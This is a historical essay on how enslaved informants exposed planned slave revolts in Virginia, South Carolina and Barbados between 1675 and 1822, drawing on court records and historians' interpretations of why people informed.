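# Enslaved informants and the betrayal of slave conspiracies

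## How slaveholders policed the enslaved, and what they could not hear

Between the seventeenth and the nineteenth century, enslaved people in the Americas planned many revolts that never began because the authorities heard of the plans first, arrested the suspected leaders and executed some of them. Often the news came from another enslaved person, as with Gabriel's plot in Virginia in 1800 and the one that a Charleston court attributed to Denmark Vesey, a free Black carpenter, in 1822. Some of those who told received freedom or money. An informant is anyone who tells the authorities or a slaveholder about a plot, whether unprompted, for pay or under threat.

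Free people in the plantation colonies had militias, guns and courts, and could usually crush a rising once they knew of it, but it was harder to learn of one before it started. In South Carolina around 1740, enslaved people outnumbered whites two to one, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*. About 20 white people and at least 100 enslaved people had died there in the Stono rebellion of 1739.

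### Passes, patrols and bans on meetings

Colonial assemblies first used law to police the enslaved. Barbados passed the first comprehensive slave code in an English colony in 1661, according to Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*. South Carolina's assembly tightened its code the year after Stono, and that code remained the basis of slavery there until 1865, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes*. It was therefore still in force in Charleston in 1822.

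South Carolina's 1740 statute, *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves*, dealt mostly with movement. An enslaved person could not leave the town or plantation where he lived or worked without a letter, a signed ticket or a white companion. Without one he faced up to twenty lashes. Any white person could stop and examine him on the road, chase and beat him if he refused, and lawfully kill him if he struck back. A white man who read his ticket could learn its date, the place he had left and the days or hours he was allowed to be away, but not what he meant to say when he arrived.

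Slave patrols routinely enforced curfews, asked travellers for passes and caught people who had gathered without permission, according to the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund. Local authorities compelled men to serve, in some places by fining those who stayed away and in others by paying those who came. *Investigating Patrollers*, a review in Commonplace of the historian Sally Hadden's book *Slave Patrols*, notes that noise from the cabins was what most often alerted patrollers to a forbidden gathering. The enslaved knew this and used sight and sound to mislead them.

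Legislators also tried to limit how many people could meet. Alabama's code of 1833 forbade more than five enslaved men to assemble off their own plantation, even if they all carried passes, but this limit did not apply to two friends talking over supper. Searchable Museum's *Illegal to Gather* lists eight states and the District of Columbia with laws against Black gatherings, and adds that people still gathered all the time in woods, in cabins and on back ways. In South Carolina, a justice of the peace could break up any meeting that might disturb the peace and search suspected places for arms. He could act on what he had seen or knew himself, or on information sworn before him, so someone had to notice something first.

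Overseers, the hired managers who directed the work, were the closest to the enslaved. An overseer could count heads, notice a missing person or tool, and hear whatever people chose to say in front of him.

In practice, this system was slack for years at a time. Gismondi (2012), in *How far will they go God knows*, a thesis on slave policing in Charleston, collects the complaints of local grand juries. In 1756 one jury reported that in several parts of the country the militia had not mustered for two years and few men bothered to ride patrol. In 1773 another found that fewer than half the required men attended the town watch on Sundays and at night, and that the watch house was often shut and empty on Sunday afternoons. A tavern keeper on Elliot Street testified in 1745 that he had never seen the guard come down his street. Some watchmen or their wives held licences to sell drink, which gave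 them a motive to welcome Black customers at hours when the watch should have been sending them home.

Grand juries complained because they wanted more policing, so they may have exaggerated the problem. Historians interpret these complaints differently. According to Gismondi, Ira Berlin thinks planters collectively wanted strict patrols, but each found it easier to skip his own turn and let the people he enslaved travel without passes. Philip Morgan thinks such complaints were rare and followed a cycle of long neglect and brief panic. On either interpretation, patrols were not a reliable source of early warning.

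Owners also hindered the patrols. One night in January 1821, gunfire woke William Cattell, a planter near Charleston. He went out to his slave quarters and found a neighbouring militia captain, Joseph Cole, standing beside a woman who said Cole had been beating her. Cole answered that he was patrolling. Cattell accepted that a patrol could enter his land and inspect the quarters, but he demanded to know why another white man was beating his slave. Gismondi treats the quarrel as typical of prominent slaveholders, who wanted protection from revolt but resented the men of lower standing who came onto their plantations to provide it.

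Patrols may still have prevented revolts without ever discovering one. The reviewer in Commonplace suggests that Hadden's research helps explain why large insurrections were so rare in the Old South, and a South Carolina judge in 1820 called the patrol law a "security against insurrection". The argument is reasonable, because fifty people could not easily march together or store weapons on roads where any white man might stop them. But patrols were poorly equipped to find out what a few people had agreed on. Hiram White, a patroller whose testimony appears in UNCG Libraries' *Slave patrol*, had orders to search every Black household for books, especially Bibles and hymn books, and to whip anyone who had one until he named the supplier. White refused to go on after two nights. Even when a search turned up a book, patrollers needed someone to tell them who had supplied it.

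### Where people planned

The Charleston evidence shows in unusual detail how the talk travelled. In *Power and Confession*, Spady (2011) used the earliest testimony from 1822 to trace the ties among the people in it. Rolla Bennett, a domestic servant owned by the governor of South Carolina, tried to recruit Joe LaRoche, the former husband of Bennett's wife, Amaretta. LaRoche called Bennett a "bosom friend". The two men ate together, at meals that Amaretta probably cooked, and apparently discussed the plan while they ate. George Wilson, another enslaved man, led the Methodist class to which both belonged, a small group for religious instruction within the African Methodist Episcopal Church. Amaretta's brother lived on a plantation on Johns Island, twelve miles out. The planners wanted LaRoche to recruit on the island because he knew the people there better than Bennett did.

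Each of these contacts had an innocent explanation. Patrols were used to meeting people on their way to see relatives and grew suspicious only when the same person travelled too often, so several people could avoid suspicion by sharing the trips. Country people came into Charleston's markets regularly, and Spady thinks the markets served as a communications hub. Some of this is conjecture, since Spady infers Amaretta's part from her position among the men and cites no testimony from her. But much of the family detail comes from the manuscript record of the examinations. The court's published report contained less of it, and Spady suspects the court withheld it to keep others from copying the method.

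Whites who overheard enslaved people could also miss their meaning. Bennett broke the news to Wilson in coded language. Wilson, LaRoche and other enslaved people usually spoke of "the rising" or "the business", and a white clerk who overheard the second phrase would have had no reason to be suspicious. The white authorities used the word "conspiracy", which, unlike "the business", implied a crime. Sometimes whites heard every word and still had to guess what was meant. Early in the Civil War, the authorities in Georgetown, South Carolina, arrested enslaved people for singing a hymn with the line "We'll soon be free", which could refer to heaven or to the war.

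The political scientist James C. Scott built a general theory on this kind of speech in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He calls what subordinate people say and do in front of their rulers the public transcript, and what they say among themselves, out of their rulers' hearing, the hidden transcript. The hidden transcript may be no more than mockery or a prayer for revenge, and most of it never becomes a plan. According to a summary of the book in Dissident Voice (2022), Scott holds that people talk most freely where surveillance hardly reaches and everyone present is a close confidant who has suffered the same treatment. Enslaved people made such places. They met in thickets and ravines, or hung quilts and rags in the cabins at night to muffle the sound, and whispered on their knees while one of them kept watch.

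Scott also ranks listeners by how openly the enslaved spoke around them. People guarded their words most around a harsh master or overseer and somewhat less around an indulgent one. They spoke more openly among other Black people, enslaved or free, more openly still with those who shared their master, and most openly with close friends and immediate family. If he is right, the enslaved were most careful around the overseer, who spent the most time watching them.

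Subordinate groups have to guard a hidden transcript against their own members, because anyone who hears it can repeat it. Scott points out that they use gossip, slander, open contempt, curses and shunning to punish members who go over to the rulers. Rulers exploit this weakness too, and among their methods he lists planting informers, which makes people distrust one another even where no informer is present. Elites wrote most of the records, and people who hid their talk successfully left no trace of it, so historians mainly know of plots that somebody gave away or that broke out.

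An episode in the Santee River swamps, north of Charleston, in the early 1820s shows how much a single informant could add to armed force. A runaway named Joe, who had killed a planter, gathered other fugitives in a hidden camp. Organised militia units looked for him, the governor and the assembly offered bounties, and a privately funded expedition searched the swamps, but none of this worked. Enough enslaved people knew where the camp was for new runaways to find it. One of them, Royal, who was enslaved by a Mrs Perrin, led the authorities there and acted as a decoy to draw the fugitives out. The assembly freed him for it. Spady sees the same pattern in the Charleston case, where organisers recruited, or at least warned, the people they felt close to, and the news eventually reached someone who also had close ties to whites.

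### Courts, testimony and payment to owners

Slaveholding governments wrote their criminal law so that reports of conspiracies would reach them and could be used. In South Carolina, two justices of the peace and three to five freeholders (local landowners) tried enslaved people for capital crimes. They had to meet within three days of an arrest and decide in the "most summary and expeditious manner". Three made a quorum, provided both justices and freeholders were present, and their verdict was final. Another colonial statute, transcribed by UNB Libraries, had the governor commission a special court that sat without a jury. It could convict on a confession, on the oath of two credible witnesses, or on the oath of one if the circumstances pointed strongly to guilt. The owner could contest the facts of the case but not the court's procedure.

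Under the act of 1740, an enslaved person could not swear an oath, but his unsworn word counted as evidence for or against any other enslaved person, and against free Black people. The stated purpose was to prevent "the concealment of crimes". The justices and freeholders decided according to their consciences how much weight to give such evidence, so they could hang a man on the word of people whom the law otherwise treated as property.

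South Carolina's act set death as the penalty for plotting a collective revolt, for taking part in one, and for being an accomplice to either. Because an execution deprived the owner of valuable property, the assembly feared that owners would hide crimes. The justices therefore put a price on each condemned person before the execution, as a basis for compensating the owner. They did not do so for murderers or for slaves "taken in actual rebellion". Slaveholders could expect payment for someone condemned for plotting but not for someone captured in the fighting, which gave them a financial reason, on top of their fear, to report plots early.

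These courts heard testimony from volunteer informants and coerced witnesses. Volunteers came forward before anyone had arrested or questioned them. George Wilson, for example, refused to join, wept, begged Bennett and LaRoche to give the plan up, and then persuaded LaRoche to go with him to Wilson's master. He was never arrested. Coerced witnesses named others after arrest, under beating, confinement or threat of death. The act of 1740 strengthened that pressure by letting the court spare some of those it sentenced together, provided it executed at least one as an example. Prisoners therefore had strong reason to make themselves useful to the court. The historian Michael Johnson has argued that Charleston's whites manufactured the whole conspiracy out of such coerced testimony. Spady answers him largely by setting the prisoners' testimony aside and starting from the volunteers'.

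"Volunteer" describes only when an informant came forward, and he could still have been under pressure. Wilson lived under the same law as the prisoners, and Spady argues that once Wilson had heard the plan, keeping quiet would in practice have made him part of it. As far as the testimony shows, he acted out of fear for his friends and for his own soul. LaRoche is harder to classify, because he kept the secret at first and admitted to the court that he would have joined the rebels if they had marched past his house.

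Slaveholders depended on enslaved informants because no government of the time could routinely collect and analyze a whole population's speech, messages or movements. AI systems can now transcribe and sort conversation on a scale no patrol could have approached, including the private talk among friends and family that Charleston's watchmen never heard. A ruler with such systems might not need informants like George Wilson, or might still be unable to learn some of what Wilson knew.

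## Court records from Virginia and South Carolina, 1800 to 1822

Official records from Richmond in 1800, Camden in 1816 and Charleston in 1822 are detailed enough to trace how news of a plot passed from the enslaved person who revealed it to the governor who acted on it. White men wrote nearly all of these records, and much of what they recorded about the plans came from prisoners trying to stay alive. The evidence for the betrayals is better because it includes letters that slaveholders wrote within hours or weeks afterward.

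### Richmond, 1800

Gabriel was a literate blacksmith of twenty-four. He lived at Brookfield, Thomas Henry Prosser's tobacco plantation six miles outside Richmond, and spent several days a month working for hire in the city. *Gabriel's Conspiracy and the Election of 1800* (Egerton 1990) traces Gabriel's recruiting from the spring of that year. He first approached men in much the same position as himself, slaves whose owners hired them out and saw little of them. He and the other leaders avoided anyone who was close to an owner or spent most of his time in the country. Sam Byrd, who hired his own time that summer so he could travel, took the plan to Petersburg and as far as Charlottesville. A Black mail carrier and several boatmen on the James River carried messages. By the end of July, people in at least six towns knew of the plan.

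Gabriel needed more men than he could recruit in the towns. On 10 August, after a child's funeral on William Young's plantation, he invited people to drink grog at the spring and laid out the whole plan. He then told those who would join to stand up and the others to sit down. Those who refused therefore knew as much about the plan as those who joined. Egerton thinks Gabriel took this risk knowingly, since he feared that one of the country people would tell an owner.

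The Library of Virginia's *Testimony in the Trial of Gabriel, 6 October 1800* records two fellow plotters' accounts of the plan. The rebels would kill Prosser and some of his neighbours, set fire to the lower end of Richmond to draw the citizens there, and meanwhile seize the guns in the Capitol. Gabriel told one witness that he had nearly 10,000 men and the other that he had twelve dozen swords. Storrs and Selden took down the *Confession of Solomon*, in which Gabriel's brother, who forged the swords from scythe blades, admitted to making twelve. Solomon also said that Gabriel chose the moment because the government had discharged a number of soldiers a month or two earlier.

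The plotters used threats to keep the conspiracy secret. One witness at the October trials said that two men at a meeting had threatened to tell the whites, and that several plotters chased them on their way home, meaning to kill them. When caught, the two men denied that they had ever intended to tell. Three witnesses at the trials of 11 September said they had heard that the rebels would kill every Black person who refused to join (Flournoy, 1890, *Compilation and Summary of Virginia State Papers Relating to Gabriel's Rebellion*).

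One of the three was Daniel, whom William Burton enslaved, and the threat may have backfired with him. On Friday 29 August a drunken recruit named Isaac told him that a thousand men would gather the next night. Daniel told an overseer and begged him to keep it quiet. Daniel did not say when he told the overseer, and there is no sign that the overseer told anyone. Isaac also believed that the governor already had some hint of the plot and had moved the guns from the Capitol to the penitentiary. In his December report to the legislature, *Governor James Monroe's Annual Address to the Virginia Assembly*, Monroe mentioned no warning earlier than 30 August, though he had told Thomas Jefferson of fears of an insurrection as early as April.

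On Saturday 30 August 1800, Pharoah and Tom, two men enslaved by Mosby Sheppard's family, came to see him alone in his counting room and closed the door behind them. Sheppard described the meeting that same day in *Letter from Mosby Sheppard to James Monroe (August 30, 1800)*. The men told him that the people around Prosser's meant to rise, kill Prosser, William Mosby and a Mr Johnson, and march on Richmond to take the guns and the town. Then they stopped, plainly agitated. Sheppard asked when it would happen and who the leader was. They said it would be that night and named Prosser's Gabriel.

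Sheppard seems to have told a neighbour before he told the governor. In *William Mosby to Governor James Monroe, September 1800*, Mosby remembered hearing the news from Sheppard in Richmond at ten or eleven o'clock. Monroe put Sheppard's visit at about two in the afternoon. Sheppard assured the governor that he had long known the two men and did not doubt them.

Pharoah had very probably just betrayed Solomon when he went home. He later testified that when he got back from Richmond that day, Solomon asked him whether the city's light horse were out. Pharoah said he had seen some of them at a tavern. Solomon replied that the business had gone so far that they would have to go on with it even if the whites found out, and that he still had four swords to finish before the company met that evening.

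Monroe posted a captain and thirty men at the penitentiary, where the state now kept its guns, with twenty more at the powder magazine and fifteen at the Capitol. He sent cavalry to patrol the roads from Prosser's. Towards evening an extraordinary rain began. Mosby had arranged for Captain William Austin's mounted troop to meet him and his men at the brook, close to where the plotters meant to assemble, but the rain kept the two parties apart. Mosby rode with a few others as far as Prosser's and found nobody. The only odd thing the cavalry noticed was that the Black people they passed between downpours were walking away from Richmond, when on a Saturday night they usually walked towards it.

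The next night was also quiet, and Monroe had almost decided that the alarm was unfounded. But by then Mosby had heard from a second source, a woman he enslaved. She came to him on Sunday morning, when he had come home exhausted and lain down. She began, "You must not tell," then asked whether he had heard that the Negroes were going to rise. She said that because they had not met the night before, three or four hundred of them would meet that night, some on horseback. Mosby did not give her name. He and other landowners then took details to Monroe that convinced him, and he advised them to jail every slave they had good cause to suspect. By the evening of 2 September they had brought about twenty prisoners to Richmond, more than the jail could hold.

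Accounts of the failure differ on how much the weather mattered. The Library of Virginia's *Gabriel's Conspiracy* says that the storm aborted the plot, while Henrico County's *Gabriel's Rebellion* attributes the failure to both the storm and the informants. The rain alone delayed the plotters by one night. According to Prosser's Ben, another man from Brookfield, they agreed to meet on Sunday at Prosser's tobacco house instead, and a recruit named Michael collected his sword on Saturday evening and promised to be there. If nobody had talked, Richmond would have been as unprepared on Sunday as on Saturday. The journalist James Callender, writing from the city's jail, estimated that the city could muster four or five hundred men, of whom no more than thirty had muskets.

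If the weather had stayed clear and Pharoah and Tom had still informed, Gabriel's men would have met about sixty-five guards at the three buildings they most wanted, and perhaps Austin and Mosby at the brook. The result would have depended on how many men came, which nobody knows. Mosby's informant expected a few hundred and Solomon a thousand.

The storm that postponed the revolt also nearly saved it. It kept people off the roads, so the warning from Pharoah and Tom looked like a false alarm, and Monroe might well have sent the guards home if he had not received a second round of reports. Arrests later ended the plot.

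Together, several informants mattered more than the weather. Egerton found that a man in Petersburg told his owner, Benjamin Harrison, at almost the same time, so the news would probably have reached the governor by another route within days.

After the arrests, the court relied on testimony from the plotters. Prosser's Ben, who had tried to recruit a man named Laddis, testified in five of the six cases on 11 September. He was often the only prosecution witness in the following week's trials, which are recorded in the Library of Virginia's *CommonWealth against Sundry Negroes Sept 15 1800*. At one of these trials, four people, including the prisoner's owner, gave accounts of a Sunday in July that were hard to reconcile with Ben's. The judges acquitted a man when Ben could say only that Gabriel had called him one of the party.

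Ben Woolfolk was a coerced witness. After his capture outside Richmond, he offered "important discoveries" in return for a pardon. He admitted he was new to the plot and knew little of its extent, but he had seen Byrd's list of recruits. The magistrates learned for the first time from the names he remembered that men in the city were involved, and arrests followed there on 19 September. Several leaders kept such lists, so a minor recruiter could give away far more people than he had ever met.

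Gabriel had escaped down the James. In mid-September he hailed the schooner *Mary*, which had run aground four miles below Richmond, and one of the Black crewmen brought him aboard. Newton reported what the crew told him afterwards in *Thomas Newton to Governor James Monroe, 24 September 1800*. Two of them, Isham and Billy King, warned the captain, Richardson Taylor, that this was probably the man for whom the state had offered a reward. Taylor had once been an overseer and must have known what to do, but for eleven days he sailed past towns and ships that could have helped him and did nothing. At Norfolk King went ashore and told a blacksmith he knew. Another man in the shop heard of it and alerted two constables, who took Gabriel off the schooner. Egerton writes that King noticed Gabriel on the docks, but Newton's version is more likely to be right because he spoke to the crew that week.

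King and Isham told Newton that they had hoped for the reward, and Moss, in *John Moss to [Governor James Monroe?], 28 September 1800*, mentioned King's "repeated applications". King also had reason to fear for himself if the constables found Gabriel aboard without his help. The authorities in Richmond had already confined him once on suspicion, his brother was in jail at Hampton for approving of the plot, and King had watched some of the hangings before he sailed.

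In his *Letter from James Monroe to Thomas Jefferson (September 15, 1800)*, Monroe asked Jefferson where to stop the executions. Virginia had hanged ten men by then. Sources put the final number of executions at 26 or 27. Egerton counted 27 dead by comparing death certificates with the state's payments to owners, but one of them, a boat captain named Jacob, hanged himself in custody. That leaves 26 executions, which matches the Library of Virginia's figure.

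### Camden, 1816

In Camden, a small town more than a hundred miles inland from Charleston, a planter made much more deliberate use of an informant. Lockley (2022) reconstructs the case in *Foreshadowing Vesey*. In mid-June 1816, a mason named Scipio told his owner, James Chestnut, that people had made him dangerous proposals about a rising. Chestnut consulted Governor David Williams, whom he served as an aide, and then persuaded Scipio to go back, work his way into the inner circle and report everything he heard.

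Scipio spied for two weeks. On 1 July parties of white men seized seventeen suspects at the same time as they worked in the fields. They arrested Scipio too, because leaving him free would have exposed him as the informant. The town council questioned the prisoners the next day and concluded that they had meant to set fire to the end of town farthest from the arsenal and take the weapons while the whites fought the fire, which was almost the same diversion Gabriel had planned.

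The court partly kept up Scipio's cover by having him testify in only three of the ten trials, no more often than Isaac, whom it hanged. But the accused men were present and heard him. The court convicted one man, Stephen, on Scipio's word alone, then took him through all the ceremonies of an execution before pardoning him on the gallows. Each of the six men it hanged had faced at least three prosecution witnesses. Of the rest, the authorities released seven without trial, acquitted two and spared two after conviction.

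Scipio had begged Chestnut never to tell his name. He said he did not want to leave the country and knew that the other Black people would not let him live there. The state bought his freedom, and he stayed on the plantation, where his neighbours still took him for a slave. Under questioning, Isaac said that others had mentioned a rising to him, and that he had liked the idea but expected it to fail because "negroes were so deceitful". As far as Isaac could tell, Scipio was also a prisoner at the time.

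Lockley shows that Charleston's representatives in the state legislature learned of the Camden plot firsthand, and that several of them played a prominent part in the trials of 1822.

### Charleston, 1822

In August 1822, Charleston's intendant (mayor) published the official version, *An Account of the Late Intended Insurrection* (Hamilton, 1822). It withheld the informants' names, but they appear in the manuscript record and in the work of later historians. One informant, a cook named Peter Prioleau, told the city council that a stranger had approached him on a Saturday, which makes the date 25 May. The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Vesey, Denmark* gives 22 May, but that was a Wednesday.

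Peter had finished his errands and was on the wharf below the fish market, looking at a ship with an odd flag. William Paul came up, talked about the flag, and then asked whether Peter knew that something serious was about to happen. Many people had joined to shake off their bondage, Paul said, and he could take Peter to the man who kept the list of names. Peter answered that he was satisfied with his condition and left at once, afraid that someone would see them together. According to Spady, Peter had let slip a remark about Haiti that Paul mistook for sympathy.

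Troubled by the secret, Peter confided in a free man of colour. Hamilton left the man's name blank in print, but historians identify him as William Pencil. Pencil urged Peter to tell his master immediately. The master, Colonel John Prioleau, was in the country, so Peter told his mistress and her son. The authorities heard nothing until the colonel came home on Thursday 30 May. The intendant was told at about three that afternoon, and the council met at five with the governor, Thomas Bennett, present.

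By then Colonel Prioleau had persuaded the Paul household to lock up all its male servants until Peter could identify the right one. The council questioned William Paul without telling him why, so that his answers would confirm the place, the time and the flag. He admitted those and denied the rest. After a night in the guard house he admitted the whole conversation and named Mingo Harth and Peter Poyas as his sources. Wardens searched the two men's trunks and found nothing they could understand. Harth and Poyas treated the charge so lightly that the wardens let them go, but the council hired Black spies to follow them.

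After a week in solitary confinement in the workhouse, Paul feared that he would soon hang. He said that the plot was very large, that its leader carried a charm against injury and that the rising would come on the second Sunday in June. The council doubted him but took precautions, giving the city guard loaded guns in place of clubs and sheathed bayonets. A few days later Ned Bennett, whom Paul had also named, offered to be questioned, which made Paul's story even less credible. As in Richmond, the first report almost failed to expose the plot.

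George Wilson and Joe LaRoche revived the investigation on Friday 14 June, when they went together to Wilson's owner, Major John Wilson. Hamilton adds that the major had earlier heard rumours of a revolt, which people traced to Black members of a church where Wilson was a class leader. The major told Wilson this and pressed him to hide nothing, and Wilson came back with the story the next day. Wilson was therefore less of a volunteer informant than the joint visit alone suggests, although no magistrate had questioned him.

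LaRoche's information was far more detailed than Peter's. Rolla Bennett had told LaRoche of the plan about three months earlier. One force would cross from James Island and seize the arsenal and guard house, another would take the arsenal on Charleston Neck, and a third would gather near the governor's mills. They would rise at midnight on Sunday 16 June.

Hamilton called this "remarkably coincident" with what Paul had said, and argued that the witnesses could not have conferred. Spady also finds no sign that Wilson and LaRoche knew of the earlier testimony. But the accounts matched less closely than Hamilton claimed. The second Sunday in June was the 9th, a week before LaRoche's date. Rumours had also reached Major Wilson, so people were already talking about a revolt. The second report confirmed that someone was recruiting for a rising, but not every detail of Paul's confession.

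The governor had the news by nine that evening, and militia commanders met at ten. On Sunday night troops and patrols surrounded the town, and nothing happened. Hamilton says the courier Denmark Vesey had sent that morning to bring in men from the country could not get out. The council chose a court on the 17th, and within a day its officers had jailed ten men, four of whom belonged to Governor Bennett. In all, the authorities arrested 131 people and hanged 35, though historians still dispute whether there was a plot on anything like the scale the court described.

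### Why they told

Spady argues that organisers confided in kin, friends and fellow worshippers until the news reached someone who had learned to identify with whites as well as with Black people. He thinks other plots, such as the one in Camden, came to light in the same way.

George Wilson, who led the Methodist class that LaRoche and Rolla Bennett attended, is the best example of this. A friend of Bennett's, who later testified against him, refused to join the conspiracy. Bennett cared about him and urged him to leave town on the Sunday night to avoid harm, which revealed the planned date.

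Peter Prioleau fits the pattern poorly because he and William Paul hardly knew each other. Spady accepts this and uses it to explain why Peter learned so little. Yet Peter's report set off the investigation, and it came about because Paul misjudged a near-stranger he was trying to recruit. Peter told the council that he was grateful to his master, which was the natural thing to tell them, but his actions suggest fear at least as much as gratitude. He hurried away so that nobody could connect him with Paul, and he asked a free Black friend for advice before he spoke to any white person.

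The Virginia plotters acted on a theory much like Spady's, avoiding slaves with close ties to owners until they needed the numbers. Pharoah had such ties after living for a long time on the Sheppard farm, but he was also close enough to the plotters for Michael and Solomon to confide in him. There is no evidence that he was their kinsman or worshipped with them. Egerton suggests that he saw informing as the safest way to his own freedom. Virginia freed him and Tom, but nobody recorded either man asking for freedom, and Sheppard noted only how agitated they were.

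The woman who warned Mosby asked only for silence. She may have cared about him, since the rebels meant to kill him early in the revolt, or she may have feared for anyone in the house that night. Burton's Daniel had heard that refusing to join meant death. Spady's account does not explain why Billy King, whom Gabriel met by hailing a stranded boat, informed. King is the only one of these informants whose hope of a reward appears in letters from the time.

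Scipio's motives are less clear. Lockley says nobody will ever know them, but suggests that he feared the consequences of a failed plot and had more to lose than most. A skilled mason could earn his own money, and Chestnut trusted Scipio with property. Spady considers him both attached to whites and trusted by someone in the inner group. Sudden panic might explain his first report but hardly two weeks of spying, though it is unclear how he could have refused once Chestnut had asked. The only fear he is known to have voiced was of other Black people, and it did not stop him from informing.

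Wilson acted out of faith, since he thought that joining would be a mortal sin. Others who shared his faith joined plots anyway. Bennett was in Wilson's church class, and the Camden plotters included several church members and a class leader. Rachel Blanding, a white resident of Camden, heard that one of the condemned men admitted to only one sin, taking communion with white people when he knew he was going to cut their throats.

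Other people refused to join and, as far as their testimony shows, told nobody. In *Court Proceedings and Testimony regarding the Denmark Vesey Rebellion*, a man named Patrick recalled that Charles Drayton had tried to recruit him about five months earlier. Patrick answered that he did not want death to take him yet, and walked off. Pompey, whom Vesey often pressed to join, said that Black people stood in great fear of Vesey and that he tried to avoid him. Another witness had heard that William Paul would risk his life if he went outdoors after testifying. Fear could keep people silent, but it could also make them talk. Silence grew more dangerous as the day of a rising approached, which may be why LaRoche waited three months and spoke two days before, and why Pharoah and Tom spoke on the day itself.

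In a public letter in the summer of 1822, Governor Bennett argued that no extensive slave plot could mature. Enslaved people might listen to a plotter while the event was distant, he wrote, but someone would always betray the plot as the danger approached. He was reasoning from plots that had been betrayed. He also had reasons to play the danger down, since the court had condemned men from his own household and he had objected to its secrecy.

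The Richmond case gives Bennett's rule only weak support. Hundreds of people knew of Gabriel's plan, which had spread through several towns over the summer, yet the first warning that Monroe acted on reached him at about two in the afternoon, with the rising set for that night. Monroe drew a different lesson than Bennett did. He told the legislature that the same thing could happen again at any time, with worse consequences, and asked it to adopt new precautions.

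## Court records and official reports from the Caribbean, 1675 to 1844

A year after Governor Bennett argued that no extensive slave plot could mature because someone would betray it, about ten thousand enslaved people rose in Demerara, a British colony on the north coast of South America. Someone did betray their plan, but only on the morning of the rising.

A late warning was more dangerous in the sugar colonies than in Virginia, because planters in the sugar colonies were fewer and had less help nearby. The evidence of how they were warned is also poorer. It comes from officials and anonymous pamphleteers who wrote afterwards, and nobody in Barbados or Antigua left a letter like Mosby Sheppard's, written within hours of the betrayal. The officials and pamphleteers too relied heavily on prisoners facing death.

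### Barbados, 1675

Enslaved people on Barbados were informing on one another by the middle of the seventeenth century. In *Resistance in the Colonial Caribbean (Advanced)*, Fletcher (2024) reprints a story from Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived on the island from 1647 to 1650 and invested in a sugar plantation. When food was short, some of the enslaved planned to set fire to the boiling house, where workers made the sugar, so that the fire would spread and look accidental. Others told the master and brought so many witnesses that the plotters confessed. The master offered the informants a day off with their wives and double food for three days. They turned both down, saying they had only done their duty.

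Ligon wrote that everyone was surprised that the informants refused, since they were hungry and loved their liberty. As Fletcher points out, Ligon was answering an English stereotype of Africans as untrustworthy, so he had a reason to portray the informants as noble. They may also have refused because a holiday and extra rations would have shown the whole plantation who had talked.

By the 1670s Black people were a clear majority in Barbados. In 1673 Sir Peter Colleton, the president of the island's council, sent London a count that, as summarised by British History Online, adds up to 21,309 white and 33,184 Black inhabitants, or about 1.6 Black people for every white person. Owners had heard that the lists were for a tax on slaves, and Colleton thought they had left out a third of their slaves. If he was right, the ratio was about 2.3 to one. The council reported in the same month that it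 could find only 5,000 white men fit for the militia and had already begun to arm some Black men.

The fullest account of the 1675 plot is *Great Newes from the Barbadoes*, an anonymous pamphlet printed in London in 1676 and reproduced in Brewer and Gemmell's *Barbados Slave Rebellion*. *Great Newes* says that "Cormantee" men, the English name for people from the Gold Coast of West Africa, had planned the rising for about three years and hidden it even from their wives. They meant to crown an old man named Coffee as king on 12 June, in a carved chair of state. Men on several hills would sound trumpets made of elephant tusks and gourds, and people on each plantation would then burn the canes and kill their masters.

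Anna, called Fortuna in other accounts, was a house servant of Gyles Hall, a justice of the peace with 400 acres. She was in the garden when she heard two men talking as they worked nearby. One of them, a Cormantee of about eighteen who was also Hall's slave, said that he would take no part in killing white people and would tell his master. Anna called him over to the fence and asked what they were discussing. He told her that the Cormantees meant to kill every white person on the island within a fortnight. She went straight to Hall and his wife.

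Hall then sent for the young man, who named several people on Hall's plantation and the neighboring ones. Anna had volunteered one piece of news, but the names came from a man who had been asked to join, had refused, and now stood before a magistrate. He had already said that he would tell, and if he meant it, Hall would have heard of the plot without Anna.

The warning probably came about two weeks before the coronation on 12 June. That fits the account in Bennett (2022), writing about St Helena, who dates the "last minute discovery" to May 1675. The news frightened slaveholders well beyond Barbados, and Bennett thinks it added to the East India Company directors' fears about the Black servants on St Helena.

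The governor, Sir Jonathan Atkins, rode to Hall's house with his guard and issued commissions to arrest the people named. A court of a dozen or more militia officers tried them. Seventeen people died in the first executions, six by burning and eleven by beheading. At the stake, an official persuaded one man to agree to confess how far the plot went. The man had asked for water and was about to speak when Tony, chained next to him, asked whether enough of their countrymen had not died already. The first man said nothing more.

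Five of the accused hanged themselves before trial, and more than sixty others were still in custody when the pamphleteer wrote. He counted 25 further executions, for a total of 42. In a letter of October 1675, summarised in British History Online's *America and West Indies*, Atkins said that he had been forced to execute 35 people as an example. More may have died after that letter, but the pamphleteer admitted that he had no details of the later executions, so Atkins's figure is the safer minimum.

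Atkins also wrote that the design had spread over most of the plantations and was far more dangerous than he had first thought. He learned this from his own inquiry, after the arrests had begun. Anna's reported words are no more reliable. In the pamphlet, she says it would be a great pity for such good people as her master and mistress to be destroyed. Brewer and Gemmell see this as the start of a long-lived English story about a submissive and deferential slave woman, and conclude that what Anna really thought is lost.

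### Barbados, 1692

Brewer and Fischer, in *Barbados Slave Rebellion (1675)*, list further conspiracies on Barbados, "real and imagined", in 1683, 1686, 1692 and 1696. They estimate that Africans outnumbered Europeans there by about four to one by the late seventeenth century. A Macmillan textbook puts enslaved people at more than three-quarters of the population by 1700, or over three to one.

British History Online's *America and West Indies* (1901) summarises a report by four commissioners who investigated the conspiracy discovered in 1692. The discovery began with Ben and Sambo's discussions about how to free some Black prisoners from the jail. The authorities caught another man, who confessed in return for his life that he was behind the plot. The summary mentions no volunteer informant.

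The court condemned three men to hang in chains until they starved. Two of them endured it for four days without confessing, then promised to talk if they could live. The authorities took one down the following day, but the other died.

The commissioners described a very large plan, based on testimony of this kind. The plotters had supposedly enrolled four regiments of foot and two of horse, and planned to take the horses from their masters' stables. A Black armourer in the colony's magazine had promised them weapons. Five or six Irishmen were to go into Needham's Fort with money and get the gunners drunk, or let the rebels in if that failed. The rebels would then fire on the ships in the harbour and burn most of the town, but keep a few of the best houses for themselves. They had postponed the rising twice because of the movements of English ships and soldiers.

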